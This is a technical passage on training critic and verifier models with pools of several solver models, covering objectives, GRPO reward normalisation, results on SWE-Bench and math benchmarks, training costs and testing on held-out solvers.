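Let p_s(z, c) be the probability that solver s succeeds after critique c of its work z, and let b_s be that solver's score without a critic. If the critic gives each critique a probability Q(c | z), the gain of solver s is

G(s) = E[ Σ Q(c | z) · p_s(z, c) ] − b_s,

where the expectation averages over the work of solver s. The simplest objective for a pool is a weighted average of the gains,

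J = Σ w_s · G(s),

with weights that add up to 1. In practice, each weight is usually the share of training examples that come from that solver.

With the weighted average as the objective, a large gain for one solver can make up for no gain for another. A more cautious objective is to maximise the smallest gain in the pool, min G(s). This requires subtracting each solver's score without a critic, because otherwise the minimum would be the weakest solver's score and training would neglect the others. The subtraction doesn't affect which critic is best under the weighted average, since it changes that average only by a constant.

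The cautious objective offers a limited guarantee for unseen solvers. If a new solver passes each task to a randomly chosen member of the pool, its gain is a weighted average of the members' gains, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. The guarantee doesn't cover a solver that is stronger than every member of the pool, the case that matters most for supervising more capable systems. The objective also works badly if one member can't use advice, because the smallest gain then stays near zero whatever the critic writes, and training gets no signal from the other members.

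### Rewards from a strong and a weak solver

Mixing solvers complicates GRPO because it scores each critique against others in its group, so the score depends on whether the group includes one solver or several. Suppose a strong solver tries four critiques and succeeds with three of them, while a weak solver tries four others and succeeds with one. Over all eight critiques, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Within each solver's four, the means are 0.75 and 0.25, and the standard deviation is 0.43.

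| Result of the revision | Advantage over all eight | Advantage within each solver |
|---|---|---|
| Strong solver succeeds (3 critiques) | +1 | +0.58 |
| Strong solver fails (1 critique) | −1 | −1.73 |
| Weak solver succeeds (1 critique) | +1 | +1.73 |
| Weak solver fails (3 critiques) | −1 | −0.58 |

In the middle column, a critique gets credit largely because it went to the strong solver. These errors roughly cancel out over many groups, because the choice of solver doesn't depend on what the critic wrote, but they make every update noisier. The right-hand column compares each critique only with others given to the same solver. The one critique that helped the weak solver succeed gets three times as much credit as each critique that preceded a success by the strong solver.

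Ordinary GRPO normalizes each solver's rewards separately if every group contains critiques of one draft and the solver that wrote the draft also revises it. When several solvers try the same critique, the designer has to choose how to combine their rewards. Suppose critique A brings the strong solver to 95% and the weak one to 20%, while critique B brings them to 90% and 60%. B has the higher average success (75% compared with 57.5%). But if the designer divides each solver's rewards by their standard deviation before averaging, the two critiques tie, because the strong solver's 5-point difference now counts as much as the weak solver's 40-point difference. Subtracting each solver's mean is safe, but dividing by its standard deviation changes the objective. Dividing can also magnify chance differences for a solver whose results barely depend on the critique.

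Polezhaev and colleagues tried another baseline with a single solver, subtracting its success rate when it continued from the same point without a critique. With several solvers, this would also remove the difference in level between strong and weak ones, but it would require extra runs. The critic trained this way improved quickly at first but later fell behind the standard version. They suggest that once most critiques beat having no critique, even the poorer ones earn positive advantages. The curves cover only 20 tasks, too few to show which baseline is better.

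### One solver's runs or two

Gandhi and colleagues compared critics trained on runs from different solvers. All of the critics learned by imitating Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the gains on SWE-Bench Verified with feedback every five steps.

| Critic | Training runs from | Qwen3-Next | Qwen3-32B | Average | Smaller gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | CWM-32B only | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
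| 8B | Qwen only | 6.2 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 8B | Both | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 4B | Qwen only | 4.6 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 4B | Both | 4.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |

In the first two rows, the Qwen-only critic has the better average and the CWM-only critic has the better minimum, so the two objectives can favor different critics. The 8B critic trained on both has the best average and the best minimum. It loses one point on Qwen3-Next but gains more than two on Qwen3-32B, which supplied no training runs for any of these critics. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that training on several solvers' runs gives a better overall gain across different agents.

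That conclusion rests mostly on one number, the mixed 8B critic's 5.0-point gain with Qwen3-32B. The 4B critic trained on mixed runs helped the two solvers resolve 178 issues in total, compared with 177 for the one trained on Qwen runs alone. At a success rate of 25%, a score on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / 500), or 1.9 points. Comparing critics on the same issues reduces the uncertainty somewhat, and the paired confidence intervals for the main gains with these two solvers imply standard errors of about 1.5 points. If the differences between critics are about as uncertain, then with Qwen3-32B the mixed 8B critic's 3.2-point lead over the Qwen-only critic is slightly more than two standard errors, and its 2.4-point lead over the CWM-only critic is less than two.

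The mixed critic also had about twice as much training data as the CWM-only critic. The CWM runs produced 4,532 critiques, and the mixed set added a similar number from Qwen runs. All the critics made three passes over their data, so the mixed critic received about twice as many updates. Its advantage could come from more data instead of more varied data. The paper doesn't give the size of the Qwen-only set, but if that set was just the Qwen part of the mixed set, the comparison with the Qwen-only critic has the same problem. Training a critic on a mixed set of 4,532 critiques, half from each solver, would separate the two explanations.

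The paper also names the Qwen training solver inconsistently, as Qwen3-8B in the passage on this comparison and as Qwen3-Next in the description of the training setup. Qwen3-Next is more likely, because Qwen3-8B otherwise appears only as a critic. If the solver was Qwen3-8B, the 6.2 points would be a gain for an unseen solver rather than the result of a matched critic.

Even if these problems were solved, the experiment would test only half of the argument for training with several solvers, because critics trained by imitation don't learn from how solvers react.

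### Verifiers trained on several models' runs

Verifiers for coding agents provide more comparisons. A verifier reads a finished run and estimates the probability that the run resolved the issue, so a system can pick the best of several attempts. It doesn't write feedback, but like a critic, it must detect other models' mistakes.

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 32B verifier to choose among eight attempts by a Qwen coding agent. With a single attempt, the agent resolved 20.6% of SWE-Bench Verified issues. When the verifier was trained only on runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate levelled off at around 22%. Training only on the agent's own runs brought what they call a moderate but limited improvement. Training on both kinds of run raised the success rate to about 27%. A perfect verifier would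 have reached 37.8%, the share of issues that at least one of the eight attempts resolved.

This suggests that other models' runs can help even when the verifier will serve only one known solver. But the improvement may again come from having more data. The mixed set had 2,636 runs, about 1,750 from the agent itself and about 890 from GPT-4o and Claude. If the single-source verifiers trained on just those subsets, the best verifier also had the most data.

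*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison with two stronger agents and 32 attempts per issue. A higher AUC means the verifier better separates successful runs from failed ones.

| Verifier's training runs | Qwen3-Coder-Flash: AUC | Issues resolved (%) | Qwen3-Coder-Max: AUC | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own | 0.785 | 58.6 | 0.727 | 71.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | 0.778 | 58.2 | 0.728 | 70.6 |
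| Mixed | 0.804 | 59.6 | 0.751 | 70.2 |

Mixing made the verifier better at telling good runs from bad ones for both agents. Compared with training on the agent's own runs, it hardly changed the number of issues resolved, which rose by five for Flash and fell by four for Max. Shum and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely the verifier's scores match actual success rates. Mixing reduced the calibration error for Flash from 0.148 to 0.033, but for Max the error was lower with the agent's own runs (0.067, compared with 0.082). These results favour variety only if the three training sets were the same size, because other tests in the paper show that more data improves both calibration and the ability to tell good runs from bad ones.

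In the Claude row, a verifier trained only on runs from another company's model did nearly as well as one trained on the agent's own runs, with a difference of 0.4 points for each agent. The choice of training solver therefore mattered little here for recognising failed attempts.

The final SWE-RM verifier, which learned from both Claude and Qwen runs, also worked with OpenHands-LM-32B, an agent that supplied none of those runs. Choosing among 32 of that agent's attempts, it reached 48.8%, compared with 44.6% for the best competing verifier. The competitors differ from it in size, training data and the length of run they can read, so the mix of solvers may have contributed little to that lead. The question is still open for newer verifiers such as the one in *SWE-Critix* (2026), whose training runs all came from one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, in one agent framework. The paper leaves other combinations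 to future work.

### Critics trained on many models' answers

Two groups have used larger pools of solvers to train critics that write critiques, but neither compared its pool with a single solver. Yu and colleagues used four Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, each of which contributed 2,000 answers. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the solver that wrote the answer revised it five times after each critique. The critic's reward was the share of revisions that a judge model preferred to the original answer, with ties counting as half.

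This design avoids most of the trouble with mixed rewards. It compares each revision with the same solver's draft, and the training objective then compares each critique only with the other three critiques of that draft. The critic therefore gets no credit just because a solver is strong.

The trained critics helped solvers improve their answers. Averaged over the four training solvers and one unseen 70B solver, GPT-4 preferred 81.1% of the revisions made with a trained 7B critic to the original answers. The figure was 70.8% with the untrained critic and 72.6% when the solvers revised without outside help. Another version of the critic, trained on a judge's preferences between critiques instead of solver reactions, reached 72.3%. Training on the reactions of several solvers therefore worked better than training on the judge's preferences, but one solver's reactions might have worked just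 as well. All five test solvers also belong to the Llama family, so the result is weak evidence about a wider range of solvers.

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, used a wider variety of models at every stage. Eleven models wrote the answers, and four others, including GPT-4 and Claude, wrote critiques, which GPT-4 checked and merged. To build pairs of better and worse critiques, the researchers had four 7B models each revise the answer eight times after each critique. They kept a pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions on average across all 32. Because every critique went to the same four models, differences in the models' overall skill at revising did not favor either critique in a pair.

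A GPT-4 judge scored the trained critic's feedback 6.07 out of 10 with this filter and 4.84 without it. That comparison is between four revising models and none, so it can't show whether four are better than one. In a more relevant experiment, the researchers sorted the answers into low, medium and high quality, and critics trained on all three levels did better than critics trained on any one of them. A critic may therefore benefit from training on both weak and strong answers, although a single solver can supply some of each.

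### Variety from a single solver

Training can also expose a critic to more varied situations without adding solvers. Caddie's critics transferred more consistently when trained at random steps than when trained only at steps where the solver asked for help, so random steps may provide some of the variety that a pool of solvers would. But all those steps still follow from Qwen3-4B's choices, so the training never includes a position that only a stronger solver would reach.

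More runs of the same solver don't seem to provide useful variety. In a side experiment, Polezhaev and colleagues compared a critic whose rewards came from one run per critique with one whose rewards averaged five runs. They gave a single critique at step 2, 3, 4 or 5. Averaged over the four steps, the training solver scored 1.8 points lower with the five-run critic than with the one-run critic, and an unseen solver, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 4.9 points lower. Half of the unseen solver's drop comes from one step, so this is only weak evidence that measuring one solver's responses more precisely can hurt transfer. Still, a designer with enough compute for five runs per critique might do better to use five different solvers.

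An earlier result from game-playing agents supports training with partners of different skill. Strouse and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained agents to cook with a partner in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains several partners from different random starting points and saves frozen copies of each at several stages of training. The main agent then trains with all the copies. It scored higher with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents that had trained with copies of themselves, and it did worse when the less skilled copies were left out. Saved versions of one solver could similarly provide a pool for training a critic, with little extra compute. They might have helped in the Caddie experiment where a critic became nearly useless after its solver trained further. The analogy is loose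 because a partner in Overcooked doesn't read advice, and every partner was learning the same simple game.

### A cheap solver, the target solver or a pool

With outcome reward, the cost of training depends mainly on the price of the solver's runs. Gandhi and colleagues put the cost of one run on a SWE-Bench issue with Qwen3-32B at $0.05. At that price, Caddie's roughly 256,000 training runs would cost about $13,000. Claude Opus 4.6 costs 69 times as much as Qwen3-32B per input token and 98 times as much per output token. At Opus's prices, the same number of tokens would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.3 million, before any discount for repeated input.

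Training with a pool of solvers doesn't have to cost more than training with one. In the table, a run by the target solver, the one the critic is meant to help, is assumed to cost 80 times as much as a run by a cheap solver.

| Solver that tries each critique | Cost per critique |
|---|---|
| One cheap solver | 1 |
| One of four cheap solvers, chosen at random | 1 |
| All four cheap solvers | 4 |
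| A cheap solver for 90% of critiques, the target for 10% | 8.9 |
| The target solver | 80 |

Yu and colleagues used the second arrangement, so their four solvers together needed no more runs than a single solver of average price. The extra burden is mainly practical because the developer has to host several models, and each one supplies fewer examples.

The main expense in training a critic by imitation is the teacher. If training runs cost as much as the test runs with Opus as critic ($0.17 to $0.27 each), adding 500 runs from another solver would cost about $85 to $135. At that price, there is little reason to train on only one solver's runs, even though the evidence that mixing solvers helps is weak.

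The choice is harder with outcome reward. Training with a cheap solver often produces some benefit, as in the writing experiment by Kim and colleagues, and it is the only option if the target is too expensive or doesn't exist yet. But the benefit can be small, as Xi and colleagues found when they moved a 7B critic to a 72B solver. Training with the target makes most sense when the critic will serve one solver for a long time on tasks with short runs. Agrawal and colleagues trained with Gemini and Claude as the targets, so this is sometimes affordable, although Asawa and colleagues ruled it out as too expensive.

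Tang and colleagues trained a separate critic for each of two 14B solvers. To reduce the compute used for revisions, they first rewarded only correct verdicts on the solver's answers, and later added a reward for successful revisions. The table shows the solvers' accuracy after one critique and revision.

| Accuracy (%) | No critic | After verdict training | After revision training |
|---|---|---|---|
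| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2024 | 13.7 | 19.1 | 23.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | 14.4 | 18.5 | 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, OlympiadBench | 45.8 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2024 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 72.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | 49.1 | 55.1 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, OlympiadBench | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.3 |

The first stage, verdict training, needs the solver's answers but not its reactions, and it provided more than half of the total gain in every case. The expensive second stage added almost nothing for the stronger solver. A developer could therefore run the first stage on answers from several solvers, then run a short second stage with the target solver and stop if it brings no improvement. Tang and colleagues trained each critic with only one solver, so they did not test a first stage that uses several.

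A developer should keep at least one solver out of the training pool, preferably one stronger than all the rest, and test the critic with it. Otherwise, a good average over the pool may only mean that the critic has adapted to several solvers instead of one. The test costs little compared with training, since 500 runs with Qwen3-32B cost about $25.
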